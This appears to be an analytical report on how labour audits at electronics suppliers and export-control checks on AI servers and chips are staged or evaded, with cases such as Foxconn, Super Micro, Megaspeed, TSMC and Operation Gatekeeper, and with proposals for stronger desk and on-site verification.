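Violations can also persist without being hidden. For China Labor Watch's *Apple's Dependence on China in Its Supply Chain* (2025), several investigators took production jobs at Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou, which then employed 150,000 to 200,000 people. They also talked informally with 102 workers between February and September 2025.

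Some of the practices they found would mislead an auditor. New workers received one day of training, but supervisors had them sign attendance sheets for two more days that never took place. For a test on job-specific safety, Foxconn handed out printed answers to copy. Several workers said they got no masks or earplugs on night shifts, when inspectors and supervisors were absent. VAP auditors review training files, which would show three days of training and a passed test for workers who had one day of training and were given the test answers.

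The factory did not disguise its most serious labour violations in this way. During the peak season, overtime usually ran from 70 to 130 hours a month, against a legal limit of 36. The investigators found the clock-in records generally accurate. Agency workers, known in China as dispatch workers, made up more than half the workforce, against a legal maximum of 10%, and anyone with access to the personnel files could have counted them. The investigators saw Apple employees in the workshop several times.

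China Labor Watch campaigns against these practices, and its interviewees were not a random sample of the plant. But it also reported that its investigators found no underage workers and that the emergency exits were unlocked and clear. A group that wanted only to damage Foxconn would probably have left these findings out.

As with overtime at HP's suppliers, better detection would not have solved the problem of excess agency workers, because Apple already knew about it. Fortune (2019) reports that after an earlier undercover investigation at the same plant, Apple confirmed that the share of agency workers exceeded its standards. Six years later, the share was still above half. Apple responded to the new report by reaffirming its commitment to ethical labour standards, according to Storyboard18's *Foxconn under fire as report alleges harsh conditions at iPhone 17 factories* (2025).

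### The case against the Responsible Business Alliance

In their open letter, China Labor Watch and its co-signatories blame the VAP's design for some of these failures. They argue that worker interviews are too short to uncover forced labour and that workers won't raise sensitive matters in large groups. They also object to the rule that auditors must confirm a worker's claim from other sources, since an employer who abuses workers often makes sure that no record of the abuse exists.

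Requiring corroboration does create a real problem, but without it a factory could lose its customers over a single false or mistaken accusation. A reasonable compromise would be to report an uncorroborated claim as unresolved and send someone to interview workers away from the site. The Alliance has added a survey app that lets workers answer without a supervisor present. According to the letter, the Alliance describes the survey as mandatory in VAP assessments, but no published document confirms this.

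The letter's signatories also criticise the Alliance's governance. Managers from member companies make up its board, and members pay yearly fees of $35,000 to $45,000, which the signatories argue gives the Alliance a financial reason not to expel anyone. They want it to publish audit results and require independent worker hotlines. Publishing the results would at least let outsiders compare a factory's score with what its workers say. The Alliance generally defends audits as snapshots whose main value lies in correcting problems, but that does not address the complaint that the corrections don't last.

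The letter's example is Foxconn's plant in Hengyang, where investigators found in 2018 that agency workers made up more than 40% of the staff. The plant then cut their share to below the legal maximum, but by 2019 it was over the limit again. Tang Mingfang, a worker there, had reported this to China Labor Watch. According to the letter, Foxconn managers identified him, police beat and questioned him, and a court sentenced him to two years in prison for infringing commercial secrets, on evidence that Foxconn provided.

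Leaks can deter staging, as the invented game showed, but only if people are willing to talk. Workers at Hengyang now know they may be punished for it.

### Chip plants and AI server lines

The Pegatron case and China Labor Watch's 2025 investigation concern iPhone assembly, and the studies that looked most closely at coaching concern toys and clothing. None of them documents a staged labour audit at a fab, a chip-packaging plant or an AI server line. There is little evidence here about those sites, but that does not show that they have not staged audits or coached workers. In 2012, SACOM listed servers among the products of Foxconn's Shenzhen sites, but most of the people it interviewed made Apple products.

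The long dispute over chemical exposure at South Korean chip plants is relevant, but it differs from staging or coaching for audits. It has mainly concerned what workers were exposed to, whether the exposure made them ill, and how much the companies had to disclose. A company can withhold exposure data as a trade secret without deceiving an auditor, and an honest audit may still cover only the few chemicals that someone chose to measure.

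The findings probably apply better to server assembly than to fabs. Foxconn assembles both phones and AI servers, and a rush of orders for either tempts it to hire agency workers and extend shifts. A fab has fewer production workers for its size and many more engineers, whom VAP interviews largely leave out. Its most serious hazards are chemical, and an auditor can't judge last month's exposure from a walk through the plant. The night shifts without masks in Zhengzhou suggest that a fab could mislead such an audit by following the rules only when somebody is there to measure.

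### Estimating the staging that nobody exposes

Exposed cases prove that staging happens, but they are almost useless for estimating how often, because the number of exposed cases depends on both how much staging occurs and how likely it is to be exposed. Suppose five of 1,000 factories are caught staging audits. If half of the factories that stage audits are caught, ten staged them. If one in a hundred is caught, 500 did.

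The chance of exposure also varies with the brand and the method. Apple's suppliers attract undercover investigators and reporters, while a company making power supplies for servers may never attract any. False records are less likely to leak than coaching, and those at Pegatron were exposed only through a graduation sign. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent famous companies and clumsy deception.

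Egels-Zandén's study avoids part of this problem because he chose the suppliers before anyone knew whether they staged their audits. He found deception at seven of the nine. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%, and these suppliers were the retailers' favourites, all from one industry in one Chinese province in 2004. The study is good evidence that staging was common among those retailers' suppliers at the time, but there is no comparable figure for the factories that build AI servers.

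## How on-site checks of AI servers were defeated

US prosecutors say that smugglers have staged AI servers for on-site checks, though nobody has documented a staged labour audit on an AI server line. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the United States requires a licence to send the company's most powerful ones to China. Server makers, Nvidia and several governments have visited buyers elsewhere in Asia to check that they still have the servers they ordered. In at least two cases, prosecutors allege that the servers went to China anyway.

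### Who checks where servers end up

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes end-use checks on exported commercial technology, including post-shipment verifications, which take place after delivery. Export control officers posted at US embassies and consulates do many of the checks, and agents fly out from the United States to do others. In the early 2020s, BIS had about a dozen export control officers and completed somewhat more than a thousand checks a year across every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. For years, a single officer in Singapore covered most of South-East Asia.

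The officers have no police powers abroad, so they usually arrange a visit with the company or its government beforehand. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the checks and sends its own officials along. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's access to US goods. After another 60 days, it moves to put the company on the Entity List, a much harsher trade blacklist. The policy gives governments a reason to agree to checks, but 60 days is more than enough time to fill or empty a warehouse.

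Sellers also visit their customers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of chip smuggling by a research group that tracks AI computing power, quotes a press account of a broker's $120 million order. The order's size triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions, and its list excludes attempts known to have failed, so there is no sign that the inspection stopped the deal.

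### Replica servers in a rented warehouse

The most detailed case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked for the company as a contractor. *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, sets out the allegations.

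The prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed executives of a South-East Asian company, referred to as Company-1, to order servers in its name. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, though they do not claim that all of the servers Company-1 bought ended up there.

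As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to remove the holds. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

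The holds were probably the best chance to prevent the diversion, because they applied before the servers left the seller. When Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the servers in the $510 million batch had been gone for about three months. Prosecutors say the defendants had filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the real ones.

Serial numbers can't reliably identify servers if their labels can be moved. Before the Commerce Department came to carry out a post-shipment verification in December 2025, Sun and another broker allegedly took some of the same dummies out of their boxes, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro's boxes.

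The two men had had the dummies since August and used the notice period to relabel them. A smuggler who always kept correctly labelled dummies ready in a warehouse would probably pass an unannounced visit.

An inspector is more likely to find replicas if the inspector, rather than the host, chooses which boxes to open. Suppose a warehouse holds 1,000 boxes and 900 of them contain replicas. If the host chooses ten boxes, all ten can be genuine, but ten chosen at random by the inspector are practically certain to include a replica. If only 100 boxes contained replicas, ten random picks would miss them all 35% of the time, and 30 would miss them all about 4% of the time. The inspector must also be able to recognise a replica, for instance by switching it on.

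Thousands of boxed servers in a warehouse should have looked suspicious even if they were genuine, because a cloud company earns nothing from servers it hasn't installed. If servers lose their value evenly over five years, $500 million worth of them in storage would lose $100 million a year. Buyers sometimes have to wait for data-centre space or electricity, and the alleged false leases would have made such a delay more believable. An auditor could have tested the leases by calling the landlord and asking how much power the site could supply. According to an indictment passage quoted by Epoch AI, Company-1 had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying.

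### Whether the Commerce inspector was deceived

The prosecutors say only that the defendants staged the dummy servers in "an attempt to pass" the inspection. They don't say that the servers fooled the US government, though news reports can give that impression. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the visit, but this doesn't show that the officer believed them. The prosecutors had no need to establish whether the deception succeeded, because a conspiracy charge doesn't depend on it.

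The timing suggests the officer may already have been suspicious. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months after the visit, which is quick for a case of this size. Epoch AI also says BIS had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment, although the summary of the indictment attributes the holds to Super Micro's own compliance team.

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies. The prosecutors' announcement does not identify who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the footage. Investigators may have had it before the visit and used the inspection to collect evidence against people they already suspected, or they may have obtained it later, in which case the officer could have believed the dummies were real. This case therefore does not prove that replicas can get through a federal inspection.

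The deception is more likely to have worked in Super Micro's August audit, because its chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was deceived. But if the auditor really was "friendly", the replicas may have served mainly to give the auditor something to count and photograph.

### Pleas, denials and an internal investigation

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he had an agreement with prosecutors and that his sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Liaw's trial began on 2 November 2026, according to *Super Micro Aktie*, an article on a German investor site. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*,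 published later that month, still describes the allegations as unproven in court. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that there was a smuggling scheme, but it does not prove that Liaw took part.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). It cut ties with all three men. Its newest director and the chair of its audit committee then led an internal investigation. Fortune (2026) reports that they hired a law firm, which brought in forensic accountants, and that both firms reported directly to the two directors.

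The company announced the results in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*, Super Micro dismissed several employees and said the investigators had found no evidence that any "current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until March. The investigators reviewed only the sales covered by the indictment and sales to a selection of other customers.

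Super Micro also said that its compliance staff had acted in good faith. This fits the prosecutors' account, in which the compliance team rightly suspected Company-1 but more senior people worked against the team. Allowing only the board to lift the compliance team's holds might have solved that problem, whereas more frequent audits would not have.

### A Taiwanese buyer without the power to run its servers

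On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted senior managers from Taiwanese firms and from the local branches of international companies, accusing them of illegally selling Super Micro servers with advanced Nvidia chips to buyers in China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight defendants, while Tom's Hardware reports nine.

An order for servers with Nvidia's B300 chips was reportedly large enough to trigger a site visit. The buyer reportedly showed a quotation instead of a lease. The site reportedly lacked the racks, electricity and network bandwidth for 130 servers, and an insider allegedly coached the people involved on how to pass the check. The visit evidently did not prevent the sale, because a customs check later stopped 56 units.

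Replicas could not have hidden these problems. A server with eight B300 chips draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need about 1.8 megawatts, plus more for cooling. An ordinary office or warehouse has a far smaller supply, and installing one that large usually takes months. A quotation shows only that somebody asked for a price. If the reports are right, the visitors could have asked to see the electrical supply and learned that the buyer was unable to use the servers. The check probably failed because of what they asked or reported, rather than because the staging was clever.

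Coaching by an insider is also more useful to a smuggler than a few weeks' notice. Someone who knows the seller's procedures can tell the buyer which documents will satisfy the reviewers and what size of order triggers a visit. The buyer can then split a large order between several front companies to stay below that threshold. This takes more work and more accomplices, so the threshold still has some value.

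### Counting servers at Megaspeed

The concern at Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is missing processors rather than fake ones. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 across Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37%, unaccounted for.

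The explanation could be innocent. Some of the processors may have been in transit, in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and Megaspeed may have sold others lawfully. Epoch AI's own model allows for the possibility that none of the processors went to China. Epoch AI also notes that Megaspeed and Company-1 appear to be different companies.

A visit to one data centre cannot reveal a gap like this. An inspector who finds the declared 10,000 working processors there can correctly report that the site is in order. The gap appears only when somebody adds up the processors at all the sites and compares the total with import records. The visits also have to take place at about the same time. If they are a week apart, the company can truck servers from the first site to the second and have them counted twice.

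US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). The on-site check took place on 24 June 2025. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* quotes the US description of it as an "on-site, in-person, end-use check" by American and Singaporean law enforcement. But in CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore*, Singapore's home affairs ministry calls it a "voluntary" BIS check and says this was how Singapore first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed.

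Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police were investigating possible false declarations under Singapore law. They interviewed Alice Huang, an executive present at the BIS check, on the day of the check and impounded her passport. They later gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role in the company, but found insufficient evidence that she had made false declarations about servers.

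It is unclear how many servers the officials saw in June 2025. The companies under investigation had exported their servers through Singapore to Malaysia, so an inspector in Singapore could have learned little about where they were. Singapore's police sought information from the United States, the destination countries and Super Micro. They say Super Micro gave only limited cooperation, which the company disputes.

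Malaysia's trade ministry visited data centres where Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed affiliate, rents space. The ministry said the visits were routine and did not clear the company of wrongdoing, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. In November 2026, the ministry was still working with customs to find out whether chips had left the country. Malaysia requires no permit to import AI chips, and has required one to re-export advanced American chips only since July 2025.

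Police in Indonesia searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the request of the FBI. The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026) cites an anonymous senior official, who said the police found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no processors. The official also said investigators believed much of Megaspeed's hardware had gone from Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. Both claims come from this one source, and it is unclear which site the police searched. The absence of processors would mean much less in the subsidiary's Jakarta office than in the data-centre space it rents outside the city.

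Shipping records show that Nvidia hardware, including H100 processors, went to Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist* reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but the subsidiary also bought from server makers such as a Gigabyte company. If only one seller acts on its suspicions, a buyer may be able to keep getting the same chips from others.

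Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its processors. A full inventory is the right kind of check because it could cover every site at once. But Megaspeed chose the firm and is paying it, as polluting plants did with their auditors under Gujarat's old system, so others will want to repeat part of the count.

On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six related firms on the Entity List, 17 months after the check in Singapore. American companies now need a licence to supply them and are unlikely to get one. To list them, BIS had to determine that the firms were acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, which is a lower standard than proving a crime in court.

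### Where each check failed

In most of these cases, the weak point was something other than the auditor's eyesight.

| Check | Why it may have failed | What else raised doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro's holds on shipments | Senior insiders allegedly worked to remove them | Size of Company-1's orders |
| Super Micro's audit, August 2025 | Replicas, a "friendly" auditor and false leases, all alleged | Company-1's lack of capacity |
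| Commerce's check, December 2025 | Relabelled replicas and false statements, which may not have worked | Camera footage |
| Site visit to the Taiwanese buyer | Obvious lack of power and racks did not stop the sale | Customs check |
| Nvidia's count at Megaspeed | It could not show where the uncounted processors were | Import records |

An unannounced visit might have helped in December 2025, since the officer could have found replicas without matching labels. It would have done little against a friendly auditor. Surprise was not needed at the Taiwanese site, because nobody can install a megawatt of power supply just for an inspection. For verifying end use, it seems more important than surprise to send an auditor whom the seller's sales staff cannot choose, and to compare the findings with records that the buyer does not control.

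Several of the sources of doubt in the table came from outside the audits. The same is true in another American case, in which an undercover agent watched workers put false labels on Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, as Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports. But these examples make audits look worse than they are, because when a visit leads a seller to refuse an order, nothing illegal reaches China and the seller has no reason to publicise it.

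### The case for checking anyway

The added cost of deceiving an auditor is a weak deterrent when smugglers can use replicas, though defenders of on-site checks can also argue that the deception leaves more evidence. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At 1.5 times, the $510 million batch would have earned a gross profit of $255 million. Assuming an invented but plausible cost of $1,000 each, 5,000 replicas would use up about 2% of that profit.

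The need for accomplices is a more serious drawback of such a scheme, because each of them could later testify. The alleged scheme needed executives at Company-1, a compliant auditor, people to write false leases and people to prepare the replicas. Sun is now in a position to testify, although the terms of any cooperation are not public.

The reply's second point, that audits create evidence, is stronger. Proving where a server went after it left a warehouse in South-East Asia may require records from China that US prosecutors cannot get. A lie to a federal officer, a forged lease or a box of dummy servers is much easier to prove. The charge of conspiring to defraud the United States carries up to five years in prison, and the main export-control charge up to 20. The threat of prison can deter an executive who is willing to risk losing a customer, if prosecutors can reach that person. Chang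 remains at large, and the buyers in China are mostly out of reach.

Prosecution also comes too late to recover the servers. In the Super Micro case, the largest known batch left about seven months before the Commerce inspection and ten months before the indictment. Checks protect more hardware if the next shipment depends on passing them. Had Super Micro sent Company-1 $50 million worth of servers at a time and waited for an independent auditor to see each batch running, a successful deception would have diverted far less than $510 million worth. Honest customers would dislike the delay, and a seller would lose orders to competitors without such a rule.

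### How much computing power reaches China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 processors into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes Chinese companies' use of servers abroad, which US rules generally allow.

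Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It first listed alleged diversions, reduced the total to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and then increased it to account for undiscovered cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It then estimated the Chinese grey market from reports of how many vendors there were and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The combined median is close to the higher estimate because both estimates have a long tail of very high values.

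It is somewhat reassuring that the two routes agree, but their ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway. An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria was 452,000, but it is only partly independent because Zakaria and Epoch AI both built on a 2024 study by the Center for a New American Security.

Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100-equivalents of the alleged diversions and Megaspeed for about 111,000, together nearly 90% of the total. Both figures are uncertain because Liaw denies the charges and the missing Megaspeed processors may have an innocent explanation. If both figures were much smaller, the first route would give a far lower estimate.

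The number of undiscovered cases is even less certain. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diversion is discovered, most likely around 25%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents had been discovered and every allegation were true, the total diverted would be 375,000 at a discovery rate of 80% and 3 million at 10%.

This is the chance that anyone discovers the diversion, including customs officers, journalists and informants. The chance that a site visit would reveal it could be much lower. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how many buyers were visited and how many of those were later found to have diverted servers. These figures don't appear to be public.

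## What desk audits can and cannot establish

The doubts about Super Micro's customer and about Megaspeed came largely from figures that someone could compare at a desk, so a desk audit can find things that a visit misses. But a desk audit can also consist of only reading a questionnaire that the supplier filled in. Its value depends on what the reviewer compares the supplier's statements with.

### Comparing statements, records and physical limits

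A reviewer can compare a supplier's statements with one another, with third-party records, and with physical limits such as power supply or output.

Suppose the managers of a factory that makes server power supplies say its 400 workers do 48-hour weeks, and the payroll and time cards match. That comes to about 82,600 hours a month. If each power supply takes an hour of labour, and customs records show that the factory shipped 110,000 of them last month, then either the workers averaged 64 hours a week, another site made a quarter of the goods, or the estimate of an hour each is wrong. The reviewer cannot tell which from a desk, but has good reason to ask the factory.

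A reviewer could not have discovered this from the payroll and time cards. A supplier that writes all its own documents can make them agree, so they look the same as an honest supplier's. Comparing the supplier's statements with one another catches mistakes and careless lies, but to detect a consistent lie, the reviewer needs evidence the supplier did not create.

The supplier often chooses and delivers the outside records, which makes them weaker evidence. A lease counts as an outside record only if the landlord confirms it, and the reviewer should find the landlord's phone number independently. Physical limits are harder to fake, but they can only rule things out. They can show that a buyer without enough electricity, like the one in Taiwan, cannot be running the servers it ordered, but not that a buyer with enough electricity isn't sending them to China.

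### Remote audits during the pandemic

When the pandemic stopped most travel, auditors replaced many visits with video calls and shared documents. *Supplier audits during COVID-19* (Castka, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studied this change through 60 interviews with 40 people at 26 organisations, including firms, auditors and regulators. It identified four conditions that affect how well a remote audit works: technological sophistication, a reputation for integrity, mature internal audits, and the level of complexity and risk.

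This is sensible advice about when to audit remotely, but it suggests the method works best with the suppliers that least need checking. The interviews also cannot provide a detection rate, since the people who ran the audits do not know what they missed. The closest thing to a detection rate is still the drop in the number of violations found when Arizona's kitchens switched to video.

Self-assessments are weaker still, because no auditor sees the site, even by video. The Responsible Business Alliance could show how much weaker by publishing how often VAP auditors contradict a factory's questionnaire answers, though that rate would exclude false answers the auditors missed.

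### TSMC's dies in a Huawei processor

TSMC is the world's largest maker of chips designed by other companies, and one customer was Sophgo, a Chinese design company. In autumn 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, an AI processor from the Chinese technology company Huawei, and found a die (the bare piece of silicon inside a finished chip) made by TSMC. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2025), the die matched one that Sophgo had ordered. Huawei is on the Entity List, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since September 2020.

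Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they probably ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the Commerce Department added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025. The department was also investigating TSMC but had taken no public action against it by April 2025.

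A fab operator knows the manufacturing process, the die size, the number of wafers, who the customer is and where the customer has its headquarters. It does not know where a die goes after the customer collects it. According to Taipei Times (2025), TSMC wrote in its annual report that its role "inherently limits its visibility" of downstream uses and users.

TSMC could have had doubts without knowing the final user. Heim argued that the design was for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for any company based in China. The size of the business was another clue. Reuters' sources said TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, under rules that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million of sales. If Sophgo had sold three million AI chips in its own products, at eight to a server, they would have filled 375,000 servers,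 and a reviewer could have asked who was buying them.

This is easier to see in hindsight, since the dies were made over several years and Heim's total came later. A desk audit might still have found the problem by comparing Sophgo's orders with its known products, but if the auditor had only asked whether Sophgo supplied Huawei, Sophgo would have denied it. The problem was eventually found by a laboratory examining a finished processor that neither Sophgo nor Huawei had prepared for inspection.

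### What the foundry rule requires instead

In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security changed the evidence a fab needs to show that a chip falls below the limits for export control. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry rule, states that relying solely on a customer's attestation is "not sufficient".

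An October 2023 rule had made it a warning sign for fabs if a chip had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the control limits. A customer could order a die just under the threshold and have another company package it into something more powerful. Fabs could not depend on reading the design file either, because contracts might forbid it and a chip's performance is hard to judge from the file.

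Under the foundry rule, a fab must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process is a controlled data-centre chip, and may need a licence to export it. There are three ways to overcome this presumption.

| Basis for overcoming it | Main condition | Whose word counts |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorised" | The designer's, after vetting or with regular reports to BIS |
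| Packaging by the fab | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | The fab's |
| Packaging by an approved company | The same limit | The packaging company's |

The fab must package the chips outside Macau and a group of restricted countries that includes China. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The transistor count is good evidence because the customer cannot easily lie about it. The rule estimates the count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, and the fab knows both numbers. If the process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre and the die measures 250 square millimetres, the estimate is 22.5 billion, which is under the limit. But two such dies in one package make 45 billion, which is over it, so the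 rule also depends on a statement from whoever does the packaging.

Under this rule, TSMC would not have had to find out anything about Huawei, and Sophgo's denial would have been irrelevant. A company headquartered in China cannot be an approved or authorised designer, so an advanced AI die for Sophgo would have needed a licence unless the package was small enough.

The rule still relies on trust, but shifts it from customers to companies with more to lose. BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. TSMC is on the packaging list, although its dies had turned up in Huawei's processor only months before. Including TSMC is defensible because the problem was its reliance on a customer, not false reports of its own about transistor counts.

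The "authorised" route is the weakest. It covers designers headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries, with no parent company in Macau or a restricted country. The designer gives information to the fab, which reports to BIS every quarter and fills in a 21-question vetting form. The questions include whether the company lacks a website, whether its order is too large for its size, and whether a freight forwarder is the final destination. The fab must investigate any unexplained "yes" further.

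Originally, designers could keep using this route after 13 April 2026 only if they had applied for approval, and then only for 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications. The rule stayed in force, but fabs could use the weaker check for about eight more months.

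### False end users in Operation Gatekeeper

An investigation called Operation Gatekeeper led agents to the New Jersey warehouse where workers were relabelling Nvidia chips. Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of processors. Two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, pleaded not guilty to related charges.

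Hsu bought from Lenovo, which supplies Nvidia hardware to other companies. The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that his first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 baseboards for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight processors. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He then ordered 300 more baseboards for $55.6 million and named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. Commerce agents detained the first part of that order in Atlanta in February 2025.

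Lenovo says this was a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. But Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asks whether the company should have checked more carefully.

Lenovo could have checked the second order against at least one physical limit, electrical power. The order's 2,400 processors, at 700 watts each, would need about 1.7 megawatts, before counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Baseboards also have to go into servers before anyone can use them. Using contact details it had found independently, Lenovo could have asked the Thai company who would build the servers and where the power would come from. The court documents do not show whether it did.

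Other warning signs appeared after the goods left Lenovo. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a Commerce Department agent's affidavit supporting the charge against Yuan, describes several that a reviewer could have found without visiting a warehouse.

| Fact | Who could have found it | How smugglers could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| No trace online of "Sandkyan", the brand on the new labels | Anyone with an invoice | Build a website |
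| No business activity at the Colorado company named as exporter | Government, and partly its freight forwarder | Use a trading company with real customers |
| Export-control code left blank on shipments to Canada | Government or freight forwarder | Enter a false code |
| Same Colorado address on papers for shipments to Canada and Germany | Government | Use a new address each time |
| "Contactors controller" and "PCIE modules" as names for the same goods | Freight forwarder | Check the documents before sending them |

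The last of these is an inconsistency within the smugglers' own papers, which even the simplest desk audit can catch. Most of the others require an outside record. The Colorado company's address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. Many honest small firms use such spaces, so the company's lack of activity is a stronger warning sign than its address. But a private seller may be unable to see the company's bank records to confirm this.

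Even the government did not use these signs at first. The New York shipping company started filing the suspicious export declarations in March 2025. According to Fox's affidavit, agents searched for its past filings in May, the same month they received information about the New Jersey warehouse. The government already had the records before that tip, but agents had no particular reason to look at them.

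### The smugglers' own view of their paperwork

After agents seized the goods, people connected to the buyers discussed how to explain them. The documents Fox quotes are unusually good evidence about desk audits because they show what people planning a false account thought would be difficult. The quotations are translations, and the case against Yuan is still an allegation.

In one document, the participants considered presenting a second Colorado company as the seller, but described it as a shell company that could not withstand close scrutiny by BIS. They proposed fixing this with "a simple company website". They also planned to decide on a chain of sales first and then fill in the matching contracts, purchase orders and invoices. A reviewer who compared those records only with one another might have found no inconsistencies.

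They were more worried about records they did not control. They feared that naming a Singapore company as the supplier would lead BIS to its bank transfers. They could not explain 100 of the processor cards and 29 motherboards, which did not fit the invented purchase. Yuan allegedly pointed out that some dates did not match the new story and that the manipulation would be obvious.

On a vetting form, a missing website is a useful warning sign only until the people who need one to pass learn that reviewers check for it. A website and a matching email address and phone number cost little to set up. Several years of tax filings or a 2-megawatt power supply are much harder to obtain just to pass a review. Reviewers should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake.

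### Too many false alarms

Reviewers cannot simply stop every shipment that shows a warning sign. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100,000 shipments are smuggled, and a warning sign appears on 80% of smuggled shipments and 1% of honest ones. Stopping every shipment with that sign would catch 16 smuggled shipments but also hold up about 1,000 honest ones.

| Signs present | Smuggled shipments | Honest shipments | Chance that a flagged shipment is smuggled |
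|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16 | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Two | 13 | 10 | 56% |

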